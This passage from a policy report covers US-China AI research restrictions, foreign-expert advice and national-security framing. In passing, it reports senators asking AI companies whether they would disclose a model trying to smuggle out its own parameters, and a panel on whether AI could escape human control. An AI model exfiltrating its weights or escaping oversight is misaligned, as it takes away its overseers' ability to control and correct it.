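| Private parameters of a small model, with an unlisted university | Probably no licence | Depends on the terms of the grant |
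| The same parameters, with a university on the Entity List | Licence needed | Same bans as for a published test |
| Private parameters of a frontier model | Licence needed on paper, but not enforced as of May 2026 | Same bans if the partner is listed |

A frontier model would belong to a company, so contract and trade-secret law would stop the university from sharing it even if the government did nothing. The Americans could also solve their problem by publishing the small model's parameters, which would free the parameters from export control and make them available to everyone, including Beihang. Export law therefore makes it easier to give a risky file to the world than to one partner under agreed conditions. That makes sense for most science, because publication is the point, but it is perverse for safety researchers, who sometimes have good reason to share something narrowly.

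Bucknall and colleagues report that national guidance typically requires academics who work with colleagues in rival countries to assess how someone could misuse their results, look into a partner's military links and check names against sanctions lists. They add that few of these tools deal with the particular features of a technology. A compliance officer can tell a scientist that her partner is on a sanctions list, but may not know whether her test could also be used to train a model to hack.

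### Two bills to go further

The SAFE Research Act, which the House included in its version of the 2026 defence bill, would have gone well beyond the current rules. It would have barred all federal research agencies from funding scientists who collaborate with "foreign adversaries", and penalised scientists for ties up to five years old. University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025) says "collaboration" would have included study abroad and taking part in conferences. An American who legally spoke at a conference with Chinese colleagues in 2022 might have lost her grant in 2026.

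It did not become law because House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final bill in December 2025, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. Physicists and university associations had opposed it, and according to AIP, the universities complained that Congress had never carefully debated it. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025) mentions a letter against it with more than 750 signatures. In another letter, the publishers' groups STM and AAP (2025) quoted the Pentagon's earlier warning that attempts to constrain open research were "likely to be counterproductive" to its mission. The final law contained the narrower ban on Pentagon money for work with section 1286 institutions.

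Moolenaar tried again in May 2026 with the SIRA Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, 2026). It would apply to every federal agency and every federally funded project, and it explicitly counts co-authorship as collaboration. It has no five-year lookback, and it lets an agency grant a waiver if the work is essential to a scientific, health or security purpose that could not reasonably be achieved otherwise. A joint test of biological-weapons risk might qualify. But the bill's restricted lists include the Commerce Department's Unverified List, which names organisations that American officials could not check, so a university could be listed without any finding of wrongdoing. In October Moolenaar was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

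### NASA's fifteen years without China

NASA has been under a much wider ban since 2011. The Wolf Amendment, named after Representative Frank Wolf, forbids NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies. NASA may do so only if it certifies to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that the work will not transfer sensitive technology or data and will not involve officials responsible for human rights abuses. Congress has kept renewing the ban in NASA's annual funding laws.

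China's space programme continued to advance despite the ban. China began building its own space station in 2021, and in 2024 it brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon. It might have progressed faster with American help, so the ban may have protected some technology. But the ban also made American scientists ask permission for harmless work. When China offered foreigners access to its Chang'e-5 lunar samples, NASA had to go through the certification process in 2023 before scientists it funded could apply for them.

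Some administrators went further than the law required. In 2013 a NASA research centre barred Chinese citizens from a conference on planets around other stars, and several American astronomers boycotted the meeting. Wolf pointed out that his amendment did not cover individual scientists, and NASA reversed the decision.

The ban has still allowed urgent warnings. At a conference in October 2025, NASA's Alvin Drew said that the agency had for years written to China when their satellites risked colliding, and that China had just initiated contact for the first time. A similar ban on AI cooperation would probably allow a channel for reporting incidents, but it would end most joint research by government scientists, including work that exposes nothing sensitive.

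### Staff, students and conferences

A 2020 proclamation by Donald Trump, which Joe Biden kept, denies visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military-civil fusion strategy. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students were welcome. These conflicting statements would have made it hard for a Chinese student to plan a five-year doctorate in the United States.

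Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) reports that he and Senator Chuck Grassley asked nine AI companies how many Chinese nationals they employed, how many of those had access to model parameters, and which jobs were closed to them. The senators cited the Google theft conviction and a report that China's security service targets ethnic Chinese people abroad. On safety, they asked whether a company would tell the government if one of its models tried to smuggle out its own parameters.

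Chinese nationals may legally work at American AI companies, although giving them controlled technology can require a licence. A company that excluded people for their Chinese ancestry would break civil-rights law and lose a lot of talent. The think tank MacroPolo, using papers accepted at a leading conference in 2022, found that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Access controls that apply to everyone would protect a model's parameters against a bribed American as well as a pressured Chinese employee.

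That conference, NeurIPS, caused the year's sharpest dispute over venues. Its organisers published a handbook on 23 March 2026 that appeared to ban papers from anyone at an institution under US sanctions. They said their California-based foundation had to obey American law. But according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that covers more organisations than the law required the conference to exclude. For example, the tool includes the Chinese AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, which are on a list that restricts Americans from investing in them but does not forbid anyone to review their papers.

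The China Association for Science and Technology accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*), and China's main computing society called for a boycott. On 27 March, after four days, the organisers withdrew the policy, apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, as Baptista reported for Reuters. But the mistake had given scientists in both countries a reason to meet less often, and The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) found that the damage lasted longer than the policy. Chinese bodies had withdrawn travel money from scientists who wanted to attend, and some Chinese researchers had declined to help oversee the reviewing.

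### What China, Britain and the European Union restrict

China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not accessing it through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies before exporting them. In the example, the joint paper would be exempt once it was public, but the Chinese team might have to register any private parameters of its own before sending them back.

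Other Chinese laws are vaguer, which can make them a stronger deterrent. Companies and universities must pass a government security review before sending "important data" abroad. Since 2023, the counter-espionage law has covered documents and data "related to national security and interests", without defining the phrase. A Chinese scientist who shared a list of failures in a domestic model could not be sure that officials wouldn't call it espionage. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

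Britain requires many foreign researchers in sensitive fields to obtain a security certificate before they apply for a visa. It can also block transfers of technology under its National Security and Investment Act. Ministers first used that power in 2022, to stop the University of Manchester from licensing a vision sensor to a Beijing company. A government advice team helps universities judge other cases. The European Union's 2024 recommendations on research security are not binding and do not name specific countries. But its main research programme excludes Chinese organisations from "innovation actions", the projects closest to a marketable product. Britain and the EU both rely more on judging individual projects than the NSF ban does.

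### The China Initiative and its aftermath

The best evidence on how enforcement has affected science comes from the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in November 2018 to fight economic espionage. Prosecutors increasingly charged academics with hiding Chinese jobs or grants rather than with spying. In 2021 *MIT Technology Review* identified 77 cases. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, in January 2022, and the department ended the initiative the following month. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, ran separate investigations. *Science* reported in 2023 that 103 of the 246 scientists the NIH had investigated had lost their jobs.

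Yu Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, analysed a survey of 1,304 faculty members of Chinese descent at American universities, carried out between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States;
- 61% had thought about leaving the country;
- 45% of those who had held federal grants now avoided applying for them;
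- 89% still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

The fear was evidently widespread, but these percentages may overstate it. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigns on the issue, ran the survey, and worried people were probably more likely to answer. Without a comparison group or an earlier survey, the results can't show how much the initiative changed the level of fear. Xie and colleagues also used changes in the addresses on scientific papers to estimate that the number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. But that number was already rising before 2018, and better-paid jobs in China, the pandemic and anti-Asian violence also gave people reasons to leave.

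In *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science*, Ruixue Jia and other economists tried to isolate the effect of the NIH investigations by comparing American life scientists who had collaborated with researchers in China with those who had collaborated with researchers in other foreign countries. After the investigations began, the output of those with Chinese partners fell relative to the others, especially when the economists counted citations as well as papers. The fall was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money, which makes the pandemic alone a less likely explanation.

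*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn et al., 2024) used career histories and publications to measure the wider effect of tension between the United States and China. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to choose an American doctoral programme, and those who did come became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2% to 6%. Scientists in China cited American work less but showed no clear loss of productivity on average. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion et al., 2023) found more damage on the Chinese side. Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans published lower-quality papers after the China Initiative began, which a supporter of the initiative could count as a success.

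None of these studies isolates AI safety research. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where scientists need federal grants and shared samples. AI researchers might suffer less because they can move to a company, download a model and publish online within weeks, or more because officials regard their field as more sensitive. The data mostly end before ChatGPT and before the bans of 2026, which impose clear conditions on whole institutions rather than investigations on individuals. The studies measure papers, citations and careers rather than safety. A 5% fall in papers could leave safety unchanged, or the lost papers could include a method that would have prevented a serious accident.

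### How much harm did enforcement prevent?

Supporters of strict rules can point to real misconduct. In 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his ties to a Chinese university and talent programme. Moolenaar released more than 700 pages of records from NSF investigators alongside the Select Committee on the CCP's *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026). The records document undisclosed posts, payments from Chinese institutions and repeated failures to report them, sometimes over several years and grants. Moolenaar argues that the records disprove universities' claim that they can police themselves.

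The records show that some scientists deceived their funders, which matters even if no secret was lost. A scientist with two full-time jobs is cheating at least one employer, and an agency cannot judge a risk it doesn't know about. But a hidden salary doesn't show what China learned. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on secret matters, concluded in 2019 that the scale of the problem was poorly defined. It recommended fuller disclosure and opposed new controls on fundamental research.

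The benefits of enforcement are also hard to count, because spying that was deterred leaves no record. The 1,400 papers in the House committee's investigation don't measure those benefits, since the Chinese military could read the papers anyway. Any special gain must have come from working alongside Americans, through unpublished results, access to equipment, or practical skill, and it may have been large in some laboratories. To estimate it, the Pentagon would have to examine what each of the 80 collaborations it ended had shared, and publish at least a summary.

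The theft of Google's AI chip secrets is a stronger case, but prosecutors won it under decades-old trade-secret and espionage laws. A ban on writing papers with researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University would not have prevented the theft.

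## Should experts from a rival state have a say in a country's AI rules?

American export and grant rules restrict joint research with Chinese scientists, but they do not stop senators from asking those scientists for advice. When Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, asked two of them for advice on 29 April 2026, critics accused him of letting Beijing help decide American policy. A country has good reasons to keep a rival's experts from drafting its laws or voting on them, but those reasons are much weaker when the experts only give evidence in public, as Sanders's guests did.

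### Seventy-five minutes at the Capitol

Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a livestreamed panel that Sanders convened to discuss whether AI could escape human control. The panel included the physicist Max Tegmark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the AI researcher David Krueger, of the University of Montreal. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined by video from China. Xue teaches at Tsinghua University and chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. Zeng runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and sits on the same committee. Sanders told the audience about both appointments.

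In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Xue mainly proposed that the United States and China look for "safe zones", subjects on which they share an interest despite their rivalry. He wanted scientists from both countries and elsewhere to develop safety standards, technology and protocols together, and both governments to help poorer countries gain access to AI. He objected to calling the competition a race between two countries, because a newcomer with a better idea could overtake both.

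Zeng went further, saying that scientists did not yet know how to keep superintelligence safe and that the world was not ready for it. He stood by a public statement, which Xue had also supported, calling for a halt to its development. He said there was no reason to let AI decide on the use of nuclear weapons. He also asked for scientists who would speak independently of commercial interests, and for governments to move from consensus to measures they could carry out.

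Neither man asked Congress to pass or repeal a particular law. But a halt to superintelligence would restrict American companies most, because they are closest to building it.

Critics objected to the panel before it began. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* quotes a post by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacking Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Rick Crawford, chair of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders "a threat to national security" that morning in a television clip transcribed in Crooks and Liars' *House Intelligence Chair Calls Bernie Sanders A 'Threat To National Security'* (2026). His reasons in the clip concerned Sanders himself, including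 a visit to the Soviet Union during the Cold War. According to Fox's summary of an interview, Senator Dave McCormick called the panel "crazy" because of China's history of espionage and intellectual property theft.

According to a line quoted by Pekingnology, the *Washington Post* editorial "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous" said that the two Chinese academics had argued for involving the United Nations in creating guardrails. Xue did mention UN bodies, but he included them among international efforts that he considered fragmented and not effective enough.

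Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders answered that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, leading American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks all contact with China is wrong, but it doesn't address Bessent's complaint, because Trump went to Beijing to negotiate for the United States, while Sanders asked Chinese experts to advise Americans.

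### What the critics were worried about

Bessent's complaint is partly about self-government. If a professor in Beijing persuades a senator to back a bad AI law, Americans can vote out only the senator. Advisers can have power even without a vote, because few senators know how AI models work, and an expert who explains the problem to them may determine much of their response.

Still, Xue and Zeng could only try to persuade senators, who remained free to ignore them. Voters also govern themselves less well if officials choose which foreigners they may hear. In 1965, in a case about the *Peking Review*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Post Office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it. Seven years later the Court let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The government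 can therefore keep a foreign expert out of the country much more easily than it can stop Americans from listening to him by video.

Covert influence is a real and separate problem. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts that were probably Chinese. One group produced comments and images blaming data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) adds that the operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds and probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has a stake in the subject, but it also reported that the campaign had not spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own activity.

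Such a campaign works by deception, because a reader who thinks a comment comes from a neighbour with a high electricity bill cannot allow for the author's real interest. Xue and Zeng appeared under their own names, and Sanders announced their official posts. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, nevertheless grouped the panel with such campaigns in a letter of 10 June (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to DOJ*, 2026). He asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign efforts to turn Americans against data centres, and mentioned the Sanders panel in the same paragraph as foreign-funded charities. He did not allege there that the panellists had hidden anything.

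Cotton drew partly on a report in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026), an American think tank, argues that an honest conversation about AI safety "requires filtering any foreign influence". A filter that broad would remove named experts along with fake accounts, even though the experts are much easier to judge.

An expert who is open about his position may still have a conflict of interest. If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not, China would catch up. Fox News (2026) connected the panel to Sanders's bill for a moratorium on new data centres, which Democratic senator Mark Warner had called "idiocy" because it would give China an edge. Xue and Zeng may sincerely fear superintelligence and also know that American restraint would help their country.

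Legislators face the same difficulty with American witnesses. Nvidia argues for looser chip controls and would profit from them, and nearly everyone who understands frontier models has worked for a company that sells them or hopes to. Congress normally asks witnesses about their interests and hears from other people. It can also give more weight to statements that go against a witness's interest. Zeng's call for a halt only partly meets that standard, because a halt would restrict Chinese laboratories too but would set back the leading country more.

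An honest adviser can still be wrong. Zeng told the panel that results by the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing might make it impossible to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe. Those results show that no procedure can settle every mathematical question or predict what every program will do, but engineers can prove that a particular program has a particular property, and have done so for important software. Zeng's practical conclusion, that nobody can currently guarantee the safety of a powerful AI system, doesn't depend on the theorems. Because he spoke in public, any mathematician could correct his reading of them.

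Advice that suits China could also be wrong for the United States. Xue described a Chinese approach in which regulators work with companies and avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public. Chinese officials have many informal ways to pressure a company, so light penalties may be enough there. Companies might ignore light penalties from an American regulator with fewer informal ways to pressure them.

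The symbolic objection is the hardest to test. Townhall's *Herr Platner Is Taking Democrat Credibility Down With Him* (2026), an opinion column, reports critics' view that the two men's presence legitimised "China's AI playbook". The transcript gives this some support. Asked about children, Xue described China's rules on online information as a way to protect children and society and to keep information accurate. He did not mention that the government also uses such rules to censor its critics. An event at the Capitol may make such an account seem more respectable. But Trump gave the Chinese government far more prestige by travelling to Beijing for a summit with Xi in May, and a pointed question about censorship at the panel would have removed much of the benefit to China.

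### Evidence, drafts and votes

"A say" can mean a chance to speak, help with the wording, or a share in the decision. The case for letting a rival's expert take part depends heavily on which of these is meant, and on whether the rule applies to one country or both.

| Role | What the expert controls | Who can stop a bad idea | Should a rival's expert have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving evidence in public | Only the argument | Anyone who listens | Yes, with interests declared |
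| Drafting a national law | Definitions, thresholds and exemptions | Someone who notices the problem in the text | No |
| Drafting a rule for both countries | The same, jointly with the other side | Either government | Yes |
| Voting on a national law | Part of the decision | Only the other voters | No |
| Voting in an international standards body | One voice among many | Other members, and governments that decline to use the standard | Yes, under the body's rules |

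Drafting is riskier than giving evidence because small choices of wording can have large effects that few people notice. Suppose Congress wants developers to test powerful models before release. A witness can explain how such models fail, whereas a drafter could limit the law to models "offered as a service". That wording sounds reasonable but would exempt open-weight models, a market in which Chinese companies lead. Foreign experts can still point out mistakes once the draft is public, so the country can use their knowledge without letting them draft the law.

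American election law draws a similar line between arguing about a decision and taking part in it. It bars foreign nationals from giving money to campaigns, and the Supreme Court let that ban stand in 2012. The lower court had noted that the law left them free to speak about political issues.

Rules meant to bind both countries are different, because neither government can write them alone. The United States and China cannot run a channel for AI incidents unless they agree on what an incident is, and Chinese experts will have to help define it. Sanders moved towards this kind of work after the panel. In the *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, issued by his Senate office on 11 May, he asked Trump and Xi to let top scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines" for dangerous behaviour. The scientists would be drafting for both countries, and each government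 could still reject the result.

### What American law already allows

Foreigners can comment on most proposed American regulations. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to let "interested persons" submit their views, and it does not limit this to citizens. Foreign companies and governments often comment. An agency has to consider the important points raised, but it does not count comments as votes, so a large number of comments from a rival state need not outweigh one good argument from an American.

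Some export rules are exempt from this procedure, but the Commerce Department may ask for comments anyway. It did so in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of “Technology” to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020), inviting people and organisations to comment under their own names and saying it would publish everything they did not mark as confidential. Xue could comment on an American AI rule in the same way.

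The procedure's main weakness is that people can comment under false names. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Americans submitted most of the fakes, some of them through a campaign that broadband companies had paid for. A ban on foreign comments would not have stopped those, and a foreign agency could get around the ban by inventing American names.

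Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938, largely to expose Nazi propaganda. It applies to people in the United States who act at the request or under the direction or control of a foreign "principal", such as a government, party or company, and try to influence American officials or the public on policy. They must register with the Justice Department and report their activities and payments, but the Act does not ban their work. In a proposal for new rules, the Justice Department says disclosure lets Americans judge an agent's statements "with knowledge of the foreign interests they serve". Wilfully failing to register can lead to five years in prison.

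The statute exempts people who engage "only" in genuine religious, academic, scientific or artistic work (GovInfo). But a regulation withdraws the exemption from anyone who engages in political activities for a foreign principal (FindLaw, *Exemptions under sections 3(d) and (e) of the Act*). Many think tanks and universities rely on the exemption (Inside Political Law, *DOJ Releases FARA Advisory Opinions That Scrutinize Nonprofit Activity*, 2022). The lawyer Pavla Ovtchinnikova and a co-author object that the limit appears only in the regulation. They think the statute makes more sense if the exemption covers political academic work, because other academic work would not require registration anyway.

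Suppose a foundation in Shanghai pays an American institute to study how AI models deceive their users. The institute need not register as a foreign agent if it only does the research and publishes it, but it must if the foundation asks it to press Congress for looser chip controls. The case is harder if the institute's researchers decide on their own to tell Senate staff that their results support mandatory testing, because they are trying to influence policy but it is unclear whether they are doing so for the foundation.

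FARA fits the Sanders panel badly. It covers activities within the United States, so it is unclear whether it applies to someone who speaks by video from Beijing. An American does not become a Chinese professor's agent by inviting him. Cotton also acknowledges in his letter that the government had not charged anyone in the network he describes.

### When the expert comes from an ally

British experts have faced the same accusation. On 21 November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department for documents on the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research institute in Britain. He wrote that GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). GovAI had sent comments to federal agencies, spoken at a Senate forum on AI and lobbied officials in Washington, and it was about to host a conference in San Francisco with the British government's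 AI Safety Institute.

Cruz cited the public comments as "political activities". On his reading, a foreign institute may have to register if it answers an American agency's request for advice. He also argued that GovAI could not use the academic exemption because it advocated policies.

Cruz's letter is weakest in identifying whom GovAI allegedly worked for. FARA requires an agent and a principal, and Cruz called GovAI a "principal of a foreign agent" before concluding that it should register. He showed that most of its directors were foreign and that it collaborated on research with the British institute, but he cited no instruction or payment from the British government. In FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*, GovAI said it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required. No charge against it has become public.

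In much of the letter, Cruz attacks the advice itself. He described the policies under discussion in San Francisco as "anti-innovation" and warned that European-style rules would put the United States behind China in AI. He is entitled to that view, but it is an argument against the policies, no matter who proposes them. If disagreeing with a foreign expert's advice becomes a reason to investigate the expert, officials will mostly hear from foreigners who already agree with them.

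The threat of an inquiry under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) can discourage people even when no charge follows. *FARA Congressional Investigations*, kept by ICNL, a group that works on non-profit law, lists inquiry letters from members of Congress since 2018. The government's use of the Act is also hard to predict. In February 2025 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, told prosecutors to limit criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage. But that September the president issued a memorandum telling agencies to use the Act against groups with foreign ties whose activities the administration considers political violence or intimidation, according to Covington's *FARA A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026). A small institute that wants to comment on an AI rule may decide that the legal advice would cost more than the comment is worth.

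### How the Huawei ban silenced American engineers

Technical standards offer the best evidence of what happens when a government tries to limit contact with a rival's experts. A standard is a detailed specification that lets one company's phone work on another company's network. Engineers from competing companies propose methods, question each other and agree on a text. A company whose patented method goes into the standard can collect royalties for years.

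In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List. Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Revises Export Controls on Huawei* (2020) explains that the resulting licence requirement also restricted what companies could share with Huawei in standards work. Huawei's engineers kept attending the meetings, so an American engineer who explained an unpublished design there might have been illegally exporting technology to them.

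Published information was exempt, and in August 2019 the department issued an opinion on how that exemption applied to standards work, but companies remained unsure. The department later acknowledged that companies had limited their participation in standards work in areas critical to national security (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). It did not say how many companies held back or which standards were affected. This is good evidence that Americans took less part, but it does not show how much influence they lost.

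The department changed the rule in June 2020, while Trump was president, and widened the change in September 2022 under Joe Biden.

| From | What Americans could share in standards work without a licence | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Published information, with doubts about what counted | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
| June 2020 | Technology under the lightest export controls | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
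| September 2022 | The same technology, plus software under the lightest controls and some cryptography | Every organisation on the Entity List |

In a statement quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US Commerce Department Authorizes the Release of Certain Technologies* (2020), the department said it made the first change so that American companies could contribute to standards despite Huawei's "pervasive participation". But HSToday reports that companies told the department they were still unsure about meetings that included listed organisations. By then the list also included Chinese AI companies such as SenseTime. CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* adds that companies had found the definitions of "standard" and "standards organization" confusing. The 2022 rule replaced them with a single definition of "standards-related activity" and, according to the Bureau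 of Industry and Security, left other export controls in place.

The worry that Chinese participants bend standards has some basis. In 2016 the Chinese computer maker Lenovo supported an American-backed coding method over Huawei's in an early vote on 5G. When the vote became controversial in 2018, Chinese internet users called Lenovo unpatriotic, and its founder said Chinese companies should stand together. At the UN's telecommunications agency, Chinese companies have proposed standards for facial recognition, which poorer countries often adopt. In 2019 Huawei and its Chinese partners also proposed to the agency a redesign of the internet's basic rules, which critics said would make state control easier.

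These cases show that Chinese companies can come under pressure to vote as a bloc and that some of their proposals suit an authoritarian government. They are weaker evidence of how often bad standards result. The 5G engineers eventually used both coding methods, each for a different job, and the proposal to redesign the internet stalled when European and American opponents argued against it. The opponents could do that because they were members of the agency. When the Commerce Department explained its rule change in 2020, it mentioned Huawei's presence in many standards bodies but gave no example of a standard Huawei had distorted.

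Bessent said he wanted the United States to set the global standard for AI. The first Trump administration had concluded that American companies could lead on standards only if they stayed in the same meetings as Huawei. Standards for testing AI agents will probably need the same compromise, because Chinese developers will sell agents worldwide whether or not Americans help write the tests.

### Safeguards for foreign advice

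Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. Before an expert speaks, an organiser can publish the expert's employer, government posts and funding, and ask whether anyone had to approve the remarks. When Sanders introduced his guests, he announced their posts but did not say whether their remarks needed approval, which is especially important for experts who cannot safely contradict their government. American witnesses should answer the same questions, because a company may also have checked what its employee plans to say. In a July 2026 letter, six House members called for transparency in debates about AI and for keeping out people with "vested interests" tied to adversaries (Office of Representative Gooden, 2026). Disclosure would let listeners discount what such people say without silencing them, though some listeners will use those ties as an excuse to ignore a good argument.

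Published evidence protects better against bad advice. Zeng told the panel that his institute had built a benchmark covering 94 classes of AI safety threat. An American laboratory could ask for the questions and results, then run the same test on the same open-weight models. If it got the same results, Zeng's government ties would matter much less. If he would not release the data, senators should give his results little weight. Repeating the test can check claims about what models do, but it cannot settle whether a country should slow down, which depends on values and politics as well as evidence.

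Balanced panels help with such questions if the organiser balances opinions as well as nationalities. Sanders had two speakers from Chinese institutions and two from North American ones, and all four agreed that a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity was not an exaggeration. A researcher who doubted that figure would have improved the discussion more than a third American who accepted it. Someone who studies Chinese censorship could also have questioned Xue's account of his country's rules. However, a larger panel leaves less time for each speaker, and including a sceptic for every claim can make a fringe view look more common than it is.

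Reciprocity appeals to people who think China takes advantage of American openness. According to Fox News, Representative Pat Harrigan complained that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table" days after Beijing had blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus. Under strict reciprocity, Chinese experts could advise American legislators only if Americans could do the same in Beijing. China publishes many draft regulations for comment, and foreign business groups respond to them, but an American scientist could not expect to criticise Chinese policy at a livestreamed event in China's legislature.

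If senators waited for reciprocity, they would lose a source of information at little cost to Beijing. Reciprocity makes more sense for rules that both countries have to write. Each government could show the other its proposed definition of an AI incident on the same day and let the other's experts criticise it, so that both sides would have to receive advice as well as give it.

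## How is the language of national security used in this debate?

American politicians usually invoke national security to argue against working with China on AI. Some former American officials cite it to argue for talks with Beijing, and Chinese officials complain that Washington uses it to hold China back. Invoking national security therefore gives little support to any policy unless the speaker explains what the danger is and how the policy would reduce it.

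### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard theory of this kind of language in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They call the process securitisation. A speaker, usually someone in authority, says that something people value will not survive unless the government acts at once. The thing threatened may be a state, an economy or a way of life. The speaker then asks for an exceptional measure that people would normally reject because it breaks the usual rules of politics. Until an audience accepts the speaker's case, the speaker has made only a "securitising move".

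At the Hill and Valley Forum, a meeting of lawmakers and technology executives in Washington in March 2026, Senator Rick Scott said the Chinese government wanted to "destroy our way of life", according to *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026). Senator Jim Banks called the AI race a "moral fight" and said China would "lie, steal, and cheat". Banks had sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would make American chip companies certify that they had offered advanced chips to domestic customers before exporting any. This would be unusual, because governments in market economies normally let companies choose their customers. In this example, the senators were the speakers, the American way of life was the thing threatened, and the bill was the measure. Their wider audience was not fully persuaded. In December 2025, Congress had left the bill out of its defence law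 and Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China.

Buzan and his colleagues generally prefer to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people have time to question the evidence and the drawbacks. The main objection to their theory is that some threats are real whatever anyone says about them. The political scientist Thierry Balzacq called these "brute threats" in 2005. A model that can help a terrorist make a pathogen is just as dangerous if no minister ever mentions it. Defenders can reply that the theory explains how politicians win consent, not whether they are right. But people deciding whether to cooperate with China need to distinguish true warnings from false ones, and the theory then cannot help them do so.

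### Four ways to name the threat

People in the AI debate disagree about what is in danger as well as what to do. Most use one of four framings, though some combine two.

| Framing | Who uses it | What they say is in danger | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A race that must be won | Trump, many members of Congress, investors, some AI companies | American power and way of life | Faster development, or tighter limits on China |
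| Foreign influence behind calls for regulation | Bessent, Cotton, some think tanks | Americans' control over their own policy | Investigations, and less weight for foreign advice |
| AI itself as the common threat | Safety researchers, some former officials | People everywhere | Talks, shared standards, slower development |
| Safety talks as containment | Chinese state media, some Chinese experts | China's right to develop | An equal say in the rules, and fewer restrictions |

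The race framing does the most damage to cooperation when people take it literally. At the forum, the investor Keith Rabois spoke of an "existential AI race" whose winner would dominate the world economy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the reasoning: whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any mental work, wins because they can turn it into strategic power. If that is true, the leader could lose almost everything by sharing a safety method that made a rival even slightly faster, and very little joint research would be worth that risk.

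But the competition is also between companies. Thorbecke notes that American developers often say China leaves them no choice but to race, although the fiercest pressure seems to come from one another. Chinese developers feel this pressure too. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to program as well as he does within a year. Liu believes other companies would build such systems anyway, so he feels he has no choice but to keep working and join "the cruel arms race". An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not remove that pressure unless it also covered competing companies within each country.

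The containment framing is partly a response to Washington's use of security to justify blacklists and export controls. Thorbecke reports that in July Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". His own government is open to the same criticism, because since 2014 it has followed a "holistic" concept of national security that includes culture, the economy and data as well as defence.

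### Security as a reason to talk

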